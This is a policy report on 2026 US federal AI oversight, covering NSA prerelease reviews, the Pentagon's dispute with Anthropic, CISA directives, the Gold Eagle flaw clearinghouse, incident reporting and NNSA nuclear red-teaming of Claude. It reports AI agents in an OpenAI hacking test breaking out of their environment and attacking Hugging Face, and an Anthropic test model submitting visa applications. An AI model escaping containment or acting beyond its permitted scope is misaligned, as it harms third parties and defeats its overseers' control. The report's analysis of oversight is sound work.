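Clause (c) prevents anyone from reading "this section" as authority for mandatory licensing. It doesn't restrict the use of other laws, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Just Security argued that the administration gave up little by including the clause, because the order relies on no statute that could support a licensing scheme and courts would have stopped one quickly.

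### From 90 days to 30

Trump nearly signed a version of this order in late May. The White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the ceremony, then cancelled it after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, David Sacks and others, according to Lennett (2026), *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something "doomers" wanted. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

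The order he signed in June was almost the same as the May draft. The main change was a shorter period of government access, which the draft had set at up to 90 days. In an analysis published by Mondaq, a law firm called the shorter period a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. The concession was fairly small, since the order kept the classified test, the NSA's role and the trusted partners. The bar on licensing was already in the May draft, although some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines.

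Reactions did not closely follow party lines. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a win for the "military-industrial complex". The Business Software Alliance, which represents large software companies, welcomed the voluntary and gradual approach, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

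### A finished framework that nobody has published

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Just before then, it was still unclear how the review would work, what would count as a frontier model and whether companies could really say no (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). A White House official then said that the agencies had met the deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

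The White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *View*. Semafor also cited a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the reviews would cover only the most advanced American products and exempt cheaper ones. Chinese models such as Kimi K3 would therefore not be reviewed.

The framework was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September, and it remained secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner asks, among other things, whether a developer that takes part may still share its model with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would shut out UK AISI, one of the few testers whose results the public can see.

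### The models the government held back

The secrecy also makes it hard to know which models have been tested under the finished framework. The best-documented cases, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, come from the two months when the agencies were still writing it.

Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that a jailbreak found by Amazon had apparently prompted the decision, and criticized the decision for resting on no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Section 3 was supposed to produce such a threshold, but a secret one would give a company little more warning.

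OpenAI's case looked more like the procedure in the order. The company showed the government its plans and GPT-5.6's capabilities before the launch on 26 June. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, publicly announced this as "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events and concludes that the scheme is voluntary only in name, because OpenAI had just watched the government take a rival's products off the market.

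Critics on the right agree. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as setting up an involuntary approval system in practice. There is good evidence that developers feel pressure, but the pressure comes from the Commerce Department's willingness to use export controls. Section 3 itself gives the NSA no means of stopping a release. No developer has publicly tested what would happen if it turned down a review, and OpenAI's delay lasted only about two weeks, so "licensing" may be too strong a word for now. Still, a company deciding whether to volunteer has to consider both the NSA and the Commerce Department.

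### Why the NSA, and what the choice costs

The order does not explain why the NSA has this role, but the reasons are fairly clear. NSA staff study how foreign intelligence services break into networks, and they break into foreign networks themselves. They can build test questions from techniques that appear in no public benchmark, including attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker. The agency also has staff with security clearances and computers that can hold secret material.

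Publishing the questions would show other countries which weaknesses the United States knows about. Semafor argued more broadly for privacy, on the grounds that the reviews are most useful for giving the government a head start on new methods of attack and defence. That benefit also creates a conflict of interest, since an agency that would like to use a powerful hacking model itself is deciding how the government should classify it. Outsiders would struggle to find out if this distorted a decision.

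Secrecy also makes the rules harder to follow. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* pointed out that most employees of AI companies lack security clearance, so they might be unable to read the details of the system they are supposed to work with. The NSA may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but is not required to.

De Mooy proposed a partial remedy based on export controls. The government has long published simple export limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment secret. Officials could likewise publish a rough screen, based on computing power or certain hacking abilities, and keep the detailed test classified. Developers would then know when to expect a review. But hacking ability is harder to measure than the length of a key, and a limit on computing power would miss a small model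 that was unusually good at hacking. Since the screen would only trigger a review, though, officials could set it low and accept some false alarms.

### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, objected in October to the NSA's director both setting the standard and applying it. If the test has a mistake, nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to catch it. The Federation proposed that the Defense Department appoint some of its FFRDCs as independent assessors. Its candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

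These institutions already do AI and cybersecurity work for the agencies involved. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

The Federation accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but considers both manageable because the centers already have contracts, secure buildings and qualified staff. This is only partly convincing, because existing contracts do not pay for new work and the order came with no new appropriation. Specialists who can judge a model's hacking ability are also likely to be busy.

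If the assessors had to repeat the NSA's tests on every model, they would use up much of a 30-day window and renew the pressure to extend it. If they instead checked the test and its threshold before a model arrived, and reviewed a sample of decisions afterwards, they would add almost no delay. This would also address most of the Federation's complaint, which is about unchecked errors in the standard. It would do less for independence, since the centers depend on the Defense Department for work and the NSA is part of that department. The centers would probably report a technical mistake, but they might be slower to accuse an important customer of bad faith.

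The Federation's other proposal is easier to carry out. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. NIST regularly writes this kind of guidance and could finish it before the next model arrived, so this wouldn't delay any reviews. Criteria would also make favouritism easier to spot. The Center for American Progress gave the example of an administration that secretly gave the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, a new model before an election. Published criteria couldn't prevent that, because the order gives a rejected organisation no right to sue, but the organisation could cite them to argue that it was treated unfairly.

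### The June memorandum on AI in national security

The Defense Department can set stricter conditions for models that it buys than for models that it only reviews. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued three days after signing the executive order, sets out how the department should use that power. It replaced the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 and applies to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with national security work.

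Its main aim is speed. Agencies had 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Several other provisions would suit a list of safety recommendations:

- Agencies must make sure that their AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" means that people can monitor a system and correct it.
- The Defense Department, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The White House reviews these methods before any publication.
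- The NSA's AI Security Center and other agencies must form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced models from theft. They may share intelligence about threats, help to vet employees or stage mock attacks.
- Agencies must give priority to research on reliability and control, if they have the money. The department already funds some through DARPA, its advanced research agency.

The memorandum also directed the Secretary of Defense to update the department's policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days and to review it every year. It requires agencies to respect civil liberties and forbids unlawful surveillance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, dismissed the language on rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

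The rules that matter most to developers limit their control over a model after they sell it. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) told contractors to expect new contract terms based on these policies.

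This rule makes military sense, since nobody wants a supplier to switch off a system during a battle. But a developer's ability to withdraw a faulty or misused model is also a safety measure, and the rule makes the government solely responsible for that decision. The same contracts could also require developers to do more about safety. For example, a clause requiring an NSA test before any sale would give Section 3 some force over defence suppliers without a new law.

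### The dispute over Claude

When Trump signed the memorandum, the department was already in court over its attempt to change a supplier's terms. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

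That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform. The department insisted on the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

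In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would name the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without its usage restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and the department ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in defence work.

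Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could be very serious. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

The department argued that elected leaders and commanders, not a software company, decide how the military fights. Hegseth said he had other suppliers who had never raised these concerns and would never have a veto. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, supported the department in court. In the institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that commanders cannot be sure what they can rely on if a supplier of essential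 AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

This is a good reason to buy from another company, and the California court agreed that the department may choose its suppliers, but it is a weaker reason to call Anthropic a threat. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered using a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security, and the department kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation. The government also conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

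### Two courts and two laws

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in California on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law behind one of the designations. That law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system.

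The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic's challenges to the designation went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law covers "any person" who may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, regardless of the company's motives. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

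Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, enforcing its restrictions honestly and openly does not make a contractor the kind of risk the government may blacklist (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The majority's reading could affect other developers, because training a model to refuse certain tasks is also a standard way to stop it from helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The ruling doesn't make every such safeguard a supply chain risk, since the Defense Secretary also had to find that the risk was significant, that removal was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would work. But a company that sells to the department now has a reason to agree on every refusal in advance, or to build a separate government version with fewer refusals. The Center for American Progress pointed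 out that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic, and believes that OpenAI took note of that move.

The department's influence has limits too. The appeals court's ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. The department replaced Anthropic with another supplier, but Anthropic kept both restrictions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The three judges delayed the effect of their decision, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The delay probably makes little practical difference, because the same court had refused in April to suspend the designation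 while the case continued.

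## CISA and Treasury: fixing software weaknesses and reporting AI incidents

The Defense Department can write safety terms into its contracts with developers, but CISA's strongest power is over the government's own computers. It can order civilian agencies to repair their systems, and it offers everyone else, including AI developers, advice and free services. Executive Order 14409 gave CISA more of both kinds of work, but made the Treasury responsible for a clearinghouse to deal with the growing number of software flaws that AI models find. The order gave neither agency the job of receiving reports about accidents at AI companies, and less than six weeks after Trump signed it, OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company.

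### Orders for agencies, advice for everyone else

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive on software updates, explains that federal information security law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security develop binding operational directives and requires civilian agencies to follow them. National security systems and certain systems run by the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

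The power can be forceful within those limits. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security issued a directive requiring civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. A similar directive could presumably make them disconnect an AI product that turned out to be unsafe, though the developer could still sell it to anyone else.

*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) reports that the new directive doesn't apply directly to contractors, but that CISA has told agencies to review their contracts with firms that support or operate their systems. An AI company that runs a service for an agency might therefore have to fix weaknesses in that service faster. The directive doesn't affect how the company trains or tests its models.

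For organisations outside the government, CISA publishes warnings and scans the systems of those that sign up. In 2021, Congress also gave it a narrow power to subpoena internet providers so that it can identify and warn the owners of vulnerable equipment it has spotted. It can't make the owners fix anything. Chris Butera, its acting head of cybersecurity, said that its authority covers only the civilian executive branch and that it encourages everyone else to follow its directives as good practice (AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*).

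The directive of 10 June shows how the compulsory side works. Agencies have more known flaws than they can repair at once, so the directive ranks them by four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system over the internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's public list of those that attackers are already using?
- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total or only partial control?

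Butera said that a flaw with at least three of the dangerous attributes needs a patch within three days. CISA found that only 1% of agencies' flaws were that urgent, while more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. In some cases, agencies must also check whether anyone broke in before the flaw was patched, according to CISA's notice of the directive (2026).

On 30 October, CISA listed two flaws under this system, both in Ivanti Connect Secure, a product for remote access to office networks. It gave agencies three days to deal with one and look for signs of a break-in, and two weeks to deal with the other (Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026)). The search matters because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

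A more serious case came that same month, when AI agents helped find two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by up to 70% of websites. The flaws let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. PHP's maintainers released a fix on 21 October. CISA listed the flaws on 26 October and gave agencies until 29 October to patch them, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. The security company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the hours before the public announcement and millions soon after.

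Agencies could have acted sooner, and the FBI and NSA issued a warning the day the patch came out. But the binding deadline came eight days after the patch, because CISA gave agencies three days from the date it listed the flaw. That is fast by government standards but may still be too slow for a flaw like this one. Private website owners had no federal deadline.

### What Section 2 ordered

Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 deals with defending computer systems. Most of its tasks were due by 2 July, 30 days after Trump signed the order. It required Homeland Security, through CISA, to issue directives and guidance to speed up the defence of civilian agencies, expand programmes that offer AI defensive tools, and help others get access to them. The White House budget office had to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding flaws, and the government's personnel office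 had 60 days to widen a hiring scheme for cybersecurity specialists.

CISA completed the first of its three tasks within eight days. Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026) had predicted a directive on securing large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, but the directive CISA issued was about updating ordinary software. It was still a sensible response to AI, because models shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it, and the standard defence is to patch sooner.

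Progress on AI tools is harder to judge. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said on 3 June that agencies would get access to an AI platform before the end of that week, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Prepares Wave of AI Initiatives Following New Executive Order*. The order also names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get help, which could include access to covered frontier models. At the end of July, law firm K&L Gates' analysis *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) still said only that such operators "may see" expanded access.

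Part of the trouble was that CISA had 30 days to help people use covered frontier models, while the agencies had 60 days to decide what counted as one. The order also provided no new money for subscriptions or for staff to help small organisations use the tools.

Access to AI tools would do little by itself for a hospital with one or two computer specialists. A model might find 200 weaknesses in the hospital's network over a weekend, and the staff would then have to work out which ones mattered and repair them without shutting down equipment that patients need. A recommendation to give small operators AI tools should therefore include paid help with repairs. CISA could reasonably organise that help, but it would need an appropriation to do so on a significant scale.

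### The clearinghouse

The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power grids. It would coordinate the search for software flaws, verify reported flaws and help get fixes to users. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. According to the White House (2026), it uses the government's existing authorities and resources and had already begun taking in reports.

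Gold Eagle addresses a real problem. Much of the world's software depends on open-source code, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. According to Cybersecurity Dive, those volunteers say AI-generated bug reports are overwhelming them, and some of the reports are startlingly accurate. If five companies scan the same program with similar models, its maintainers may get five reports of the same bug.

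A report goes first to the Gold Eagle software, which CISA and the Treasury released in August (ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). The software helps to check the report and discard duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's standards become cases in VINCE, an online platform where the person who found the flaw, the software's maker and a coordinator can work on a repair before anyone publishes the details. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, one of the Defense Department's FFRDCs, runs VINCE. According to K&L Gates, the platform dates from 2020 and the institute has coordinated work on software flaws since 1988, although some early coverage described the platform as new.

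The government also plans to search for flaws itself. A senior official said it would use companies' private models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. A month earlier, the government had forced the latest version of Mythos offline.

Gold Eagle can ask a company to repair a flaw but cannot order it to. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that, at the launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, experts told Geller (2026) that the government's promises were overblown, but that the initiative might do some good by helping organisations decide what to repair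 first.

The PHP flaws were the kind of case Gold Eagle exists for, since AI agents had helped to find them and open-source maintainers had to fix them. OpenAI said that it had led a coalition of researchers and security companies that worked on the flaws for two months. Associated Press' *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw* (2026) mentioned the security companies Wiz and Cloudflare but not Gold Eagle, which may still have helped. If it didn't, the largest AI companies can apparently organise a big repair without it, and Gold Eagle may be more useful to people who find flaws but don't have OpenAI's contacts.

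### Why the Treasury leads

The order does not explain why the Treasury leads. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, already had a prominent role in the administration's decisions on frontier models. A department whose head has the President's attention can get other agencies to cooperate. The Treasury also knows the banks, which have money for security and good reason to worry about hackers. K&L Gates expected financial institutions to be among the first that Gold Eagle approached.

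CISA has most of what the clearinghouse needs to operate. It sponsors VINCE and works with water companies, hospitals and other sectors that the Treasury rarely meets. Its legal authority is also clearer, because a statute lets the Secretary of Homeland Security set procedures for coordinating the disclosure of flaws, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. The Treasury has to rely on others for some of this. K&L Gates noted that a defence-sponsored FFRDC may work for other departments only under limited authorities, so the Treasury's choice of contract could affect how the program runs.

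In November the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, took systems offline after a hack and had not disclosed what the attackers might have seen, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Treasury's financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*. One breach is little evidence about the safety of a platform that Carnegie Mellon helped to build. But banks have to decide whether to give the clearinghouse details of flaws they have not yet repaired, and some will probably hesitate.

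On the whole, CISA would have been the more natural lead for a programme that covers every sector, with the Treasury in charge of the part for banks. The best argument for the actual arrangement is that CISA was short of staff and had only an acting director.

### Legal protection for people who share

Companies hesitate to tell the government about software weaknesses because regulators, rivals or customers' lawyers could get the information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, also abbreviated CISA, reduces that risk. It protects companies that share cyber threat information under its conditions from lawsuits and antitrust claims over the sharing, and it exempts the information from freedom of information requests. A senior official told reporters that the Act makes Gold Eagle possible, according to The Record.

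The Act has been an unreliable basis for sharing information. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress then revived it through short extensions, with further brief gaps. When Gold Eagle began, the protection ran only until 30 September 2026. Congress evidently extended it again, because by 12 November the expiry date was in December. But Congress had not granted the long renewal that companies want before they build a sharing programme around the Act.

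K&L Gates also warned that the protections do not apply automatically. A report sent through a university's platform might not count as sharing with the federal government. Independent researchers have even less protection. The Justice Department tells prosecutors not to charge people who look for flaws in good faith, but that policy doesn't stop a private lawsuit or a state prosecution, and a later administration could change it.

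### The attack on Hugging Face, date by date

Reporting an incident that has already happened falls under different rules from reporting a software flaw that somebody might exploit later. Federal law barely covered the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in July when they broke out of the test environment and attacked the platform. OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August.

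The federal law that comes closest to requiring AI incident reports is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It requires covered organisations to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. But the duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. The final rule does not seem to have been in force in July, since White House advisers were still discussing in November how to encourage critical industries to report attacks.

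The table sets the known dates beside a hypothetical 72-hour rule that covered both companies.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Federal report required | Under a 72-hour rule for both companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | None that clearly applied | Hugging Face's 72 hours begin when it recognises a serious incident |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | None that clearly applied | Its report to CISA is due, if it recognised the attack on 13 July |
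| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | None that clearly applied | OpenAI's 72 hours begin, so its report is due on 23 July |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | None that clearly applied | Both companies should already have sent CISA any important new findings |

Either company could have called CISA or the FBI voluntarily at any point, and such calls often stay private. The third row shows most clearly what a rule would change. OpenAI's full report appeared 37 days after it identified its own agents as the likely attackers, while a 72-hour rule would have required it to report that finding to the government within three days.

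The rule CISA proposed under CIRCIA would not have done this. It covers organisations in critical infrastructure sectors that are larger than small businesses, and some smaller ones. A leading AI developer would probably qualify as a large company in the information technology sector, but organisations only have to report incidents that they suffer themselves. A developer would probably have to report the theft of an unreleased model, but if its agents broke into someone else's network, the duty to report would fall on the victim, who might not know where the attack came from. For example, Hugging Face could have submitted a complete report on 16 July without mentioning OpenAI.

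Other reporting rules are no better suited to the attack. Public companies must tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but neither company was publicly traded in July. Defence contractors must report an incident affecting protected military information within 72 hours, but that rule would apply only if the attack had reached such information.

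Since January 2026, California has required AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, but it also includes a model deceiving its developer outside a test. An attack that began in a test and physically hurt nobody would probably not count.

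Executive Order 14409 may even give developers a reason not to report incidents. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". Prosecutors would generally have to prove intent, which is difficult when an agent acts in a way its developer did not plan. Still, a company's lawyers would want to settle the question of intent before anyone sent the government a detailed account of an incident.

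### The November talks

By October, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force had warned AI companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official and a vice chair of the task force, was assigned to build a system for developers to give early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and similar events. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting on 15 October, so its leaders' warning about delays was not backed by a reporting duty.

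The subject came up again on 12 November, when Michael described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, CNA reported, citing an administration spokesperson. Members also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could disclose weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The spokesperson's account included no reporting deadline in hours and no definition of an incident. The task force's 120 days run until about 12 February 2027.

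Protection from lawsuits may be enough to persuade a power company that has suffered an attack to report it. But a developer whose agent caused the attack may owe the victim compensation. Giving the developer full immunity would be hard to justify to the victim and would weaken the developer's incentive to keep its agents under control.

CIRCIA offers a useful compromise because it stops regulators from punishing a company based on its report alone and keeps the report out of court, but leaves the company liable for the incident itself. Congress could apply the same terms to developers and add a duty to report attacks that their own models carry out. The 2015 Act would be a weaker basis because it protects the sharing of technical information about threats, which might not include an explanation of why a model left its test environment.

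Michael's role is also a problem because his employer, the Defense Department, is still in court with Anthropic over the department's decision to call the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic would have to tell the same department about its worst mistakes. Developers might be more candid with CISA, which doesn't buy their models for military use and is already responsible for collecting incident reports under CIRCIA. However, the Defense Department has far more people and money than CISA.

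### Fewer people for more work

CISA had about 3,400 employees when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and about 2,400 by the end of that year, a loss of nearly 30%. In its 2026 budget request, the administration asked Congress to cut CISA's funding by almost $500 million, to about $2.4 billion. The staff losses and the budget request both came before Executive Order 14409 gave CISA more to do. In November the White House was also reorganising how it handles cybersecurity after a change of leadership, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

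The staff cuts affect CISA's directives less than its services. A few specialists can write a directive that binds every civilian agency, and the agencies then do most of the work. Butera was confident that the agencies could meet the three-day deadline despite losing staff themselves, and CISA offered to help them assess possible break-ins. By contrast, the number of people needed to help rural hospitals grows in proportion to the number of hospitals.

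CISA estimated that its proposed CIRCIA rule would cover more than 300,000 organisations, so adding the handful of companies that build frontier models would hardly change the number of reports. But CISA would need staff who could read an account of an agent's behaviour and judge whether another developer's agents might do the same. CAISI has people with that skill, though not many. If Michael's system sends the reports to the Defense Department instead, somebody will still have to warn the hospitals and water companies that an escaped agent might reach next, and CISA is the agency that has their contact details.

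## The Energy Department: testing models for nuclear weapons knowledge

Another agency could not easily acquire the Energy Department's knowledge of nuclear weapons, although it could copy CISA's contact list. The department designs and maintains the country's warheads through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a largely self-contained agency within it. In April 2024, NNSA began testing whether Anthropic's models could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. Two senators want the department to test every advanced model for many other dangers as well, and to fine developers who refuse to take part.

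### Why the test can hardly go elsewhere

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists until the government decides to release it. Most other government secrets become classified only when an official decides to classify them. On the government's reading of the Act, a physicist who works out a warhead design at home has produced Restricted Data. Congress could not have considered in 1954 whether the law would also cover a chatbot's answer.

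Tests of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge are unusually hard for outsiders to run. If a model gives a confident, detailed answer about a warhead, the tester has to know whether it is right, because a wrong answer might set a would-be bomb-maker back by years. But a developer can't just write an answer key, because the key would be Restricted Data. Even a list of good questions could reveal which problems are hardest to solve. To run these tests, CAISI would need staff with the right clearances, secure computers and years of weapons experience, and it has struggled to pay for its existing work.

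The people who already have all this work mainly at NNSA and its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Some Defense Department staff may also see Restricted Data, but their department does not design the warheads. The Department of Energy AI Act, a 2024 bill in Congress, made a wider case for the department, citing the national laboratories' 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers and NNSA's classified computing for maintaining the nuclear stockpile. President Biden assigned the department to test AI for nuclear risks in a memorandum that year, which President Trump has since replaced.

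### Testing Claude

NNSA staff first "red-teamed" Claude 3 Sonnet, acting as malicious users and trying to get dangerous help from it. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the pilot programme would run until February 2025 and had moved on to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NNSA ran the tests in a top secret environment, where testers can type secrets into a model without sending them to the developer's ordinary servers. Anthropic believed no frontier model had been tested in such an environment before.

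Anthropic has described the procedure in some detail but not Claude's results. Withholding them is understandable, since people could use a public score to choose which model to try. But without the results, outsiders can't judge whether the danger was serious in 2024 or how it has changed since.

After a year of red-teaming, the two sides began to build a classifier that Anthropic could use every day. The classifier is a second AI system that reads conversations with Claude and labels them as worrying or harmless. It should flag someone seeking help with a weapon, but not a student asking how a reactor works.

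NNSA could not show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to show NNSA its users' conversations. NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs that was safe to share with Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Anthropic then used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial test questions, some worrying and some harmless, so nobody at NNSA had to read real users' messages. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process. Anthropic considered this exchange between a security agency and a private company harder than the technical work.

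### What the numbers show

Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025. The test set had more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It labeled the other 5.2% of harmful prompts benign, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

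Since all the mistakes were missed harmful prompts, harmful prompts must have made up about 73% of the test set (the 3.8% overall error rate divided by the 5.2% miss rate). In a set of 300, that would be about 219 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and only 81 harmless ones. The lack of false alarms on those 81 is encouraging, but by the usual statistical rule of thumb, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%.

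Even a false-alarm rate that low would matter, because real conversations about building nuclear weapons are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations on nuclear topics were harmful. The classifier would catch about 95 of them, but a false-alarm rate of 1% would add about 10,000 mistaken flags, which a person or another program would have to sort through.

Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second Anthropic tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, used the extra context to correctly identify them as harmless. The classifier also caught worrying prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well on real traffic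 but gave no detection or false-alarm rate for that traffic, so the evidence from actual use is limited to a few anecdotes.

The test also could not show whether NNSA's list was complete. Anthropic built both the classifier and the test prompts from material NNSA supplied, so any type of dangerous question missing from the list would probably be missing from the test too. NNSA may have left some things off deliberately, because listing a warning sign can reveal a secret.

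### Whether other developers use it

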